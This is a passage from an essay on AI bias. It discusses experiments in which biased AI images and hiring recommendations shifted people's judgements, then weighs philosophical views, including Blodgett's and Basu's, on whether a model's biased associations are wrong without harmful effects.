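The faces did not belong to different social groups, so this experiment shows how a bias spreads but not that stereotypes spread in the same way. Another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments tested a stereotype more directly. They showed people images of financial managers made by Stable Diffusion, a program that produces pictures from written descriptions. Most of the images showed white men. When asked which of several people was most likely to be a financial manager, participants picked a white man about 32% of the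 time before seeing the images and about 38% afterwards. The increase is modest, but it came from a brief exposure to pictures containing no claims about anyone. The experiment does not show how long the change would last.

Hiring experiments test decisions more directly. In 2025, Kyra Wilson, Aylin Caliskan and colleagues asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 kinds of job with the help of a simulated AI system. The researchers controlled which race the system favoured and made the main candidates equally qualified. People who saw unbiased recommendations, or none, chose candidates of different races at similar rates. When the system favoured one race, people favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. Some were swayed even though they thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant.

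Companies often say that a human makes the final decision, but this experiment gives reason to doubt that human review removes much bias. However, the 90% figure comes from conditions that favoured following the system. The candidates were equally good, so participants had no strong reason to overrule it. The participants were also online volunteers playing recruiters. A professional who has to work with the new employee might read the applications more carefully, though one with hundreds to read in little time might not.

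In the same experiment, participants who took an IAT before choosing were 13% more likely to select candidates who went against common stereotypes about race and status. The IAT may therefore be more useful as a reminder than as a way to identify people who discriminate.

These experiments show that biased output can change what people think and do, but not that a model's emotion profile predicts the size of that change. Wilson and colleagues set their system's bias directly, and Glickman and Sharot's programs produced judgements and images, not words such as *rabid* or *gross*. To test Choenni and colleagues' claim, a researcher would have to give readers text from models with different emotion profiles, then measure how the readers treat the groups in question.

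### Whether a bias needs an effect to be wrong

So far, a bias has counted as serious if it harms people, such as by denying them a job or fair treatment by the police. On one moral view, only such harms matter. If RoBERTa ranks *gross* highly for gay people but no system built on it treats anyone differently, and no reader sees the word, then the association is unimportant and developers should spend their time on something else. An advantage of this view is that it makes clear what developers should measure. It also explains why a tiny bias in a widely used hiring program can be worse than a shocking word list in a research paper.

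In a 2020 survey of 146 papers on bias in language technology, Su Lin Blodgett and three colleagues distinguish *allocational* harms, in which a system distributes jobs, loans or other goods unfairly, from *representational* harms, in which it demeans a group or fails to acknowledge it. Many of the papers treated demeaning portrayals as a problem only because they might later lead to unfair allocation. Blodgett and her colleagues argue that such portrayals are harmful in their own right.

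Someone who cares only about effects can accept part of this. If a gay teenager asks a chatbot about gay people and reads an insult, the hurt is an effect, even if no employer is involved. The two views disagree when nobody is hurt or influenced. Suppose a model writes thousands of bedtime stories in which every cleaner is an immigrant and no doctor is, and suppose (unrealistically) that this changes no reader's opinions or feelings. Someone who cares only about effects would have no objection, but someone who holds the other view would still have a reason to change the stories, because they place immigrants below other people.

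Even the second view seems to require that someone be portrayed, and an association that never affects any text does not portray anyone. This view therefore makes developers responsible more for what their models write than for what the models encode.

The philosopher Rima Basu goes further and argues that a belief can wrong someone by itself. One of her cases involves the idea that Black diners tip badly. A waiter might see statistics that support this, conclude that a particular Black customer will leave a small tip, and still serve him as well as everyone else. On Basu's view, the waiter would wrong the customer by believing this of him because of his race, even if the customer never finds out and does tip badly. People care what others think of them as well as how others treat them. Critics reply that we can't choose our beliefs as we choose our actions, and that it is odd to blame someone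 for following the evidence.

If Basu is right, it matters morally whether an association is a belief. A model that has only learned that people call bankers dishonest is more like a library that contains insulting books, which can't wrong anyone through its beliefs because it has none. If a model believes that a particular banker is dishonest because he is a banker, it meets one condition for wronging him by believing it, but probably not the only one. A dog may believe that postmen are dangerous, but few people would say that it wrongs the postman, because a dog can't be expected to think fairly. A model would presumably also have to be capable of moral responsibility, which is a much stronger claim than that it has beliefs.

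Basu's view applies more easily to the people who use a model. Suppose a recruiter reads a model's slightly cold summary of an application, comes to think the applicant is lazy because of her background, and hires her anyway because she has the best qualifications. She may never learn what the recruiter thought, but if beliefs can wrong people, the model's bias has still led the recruiter to wrong her.
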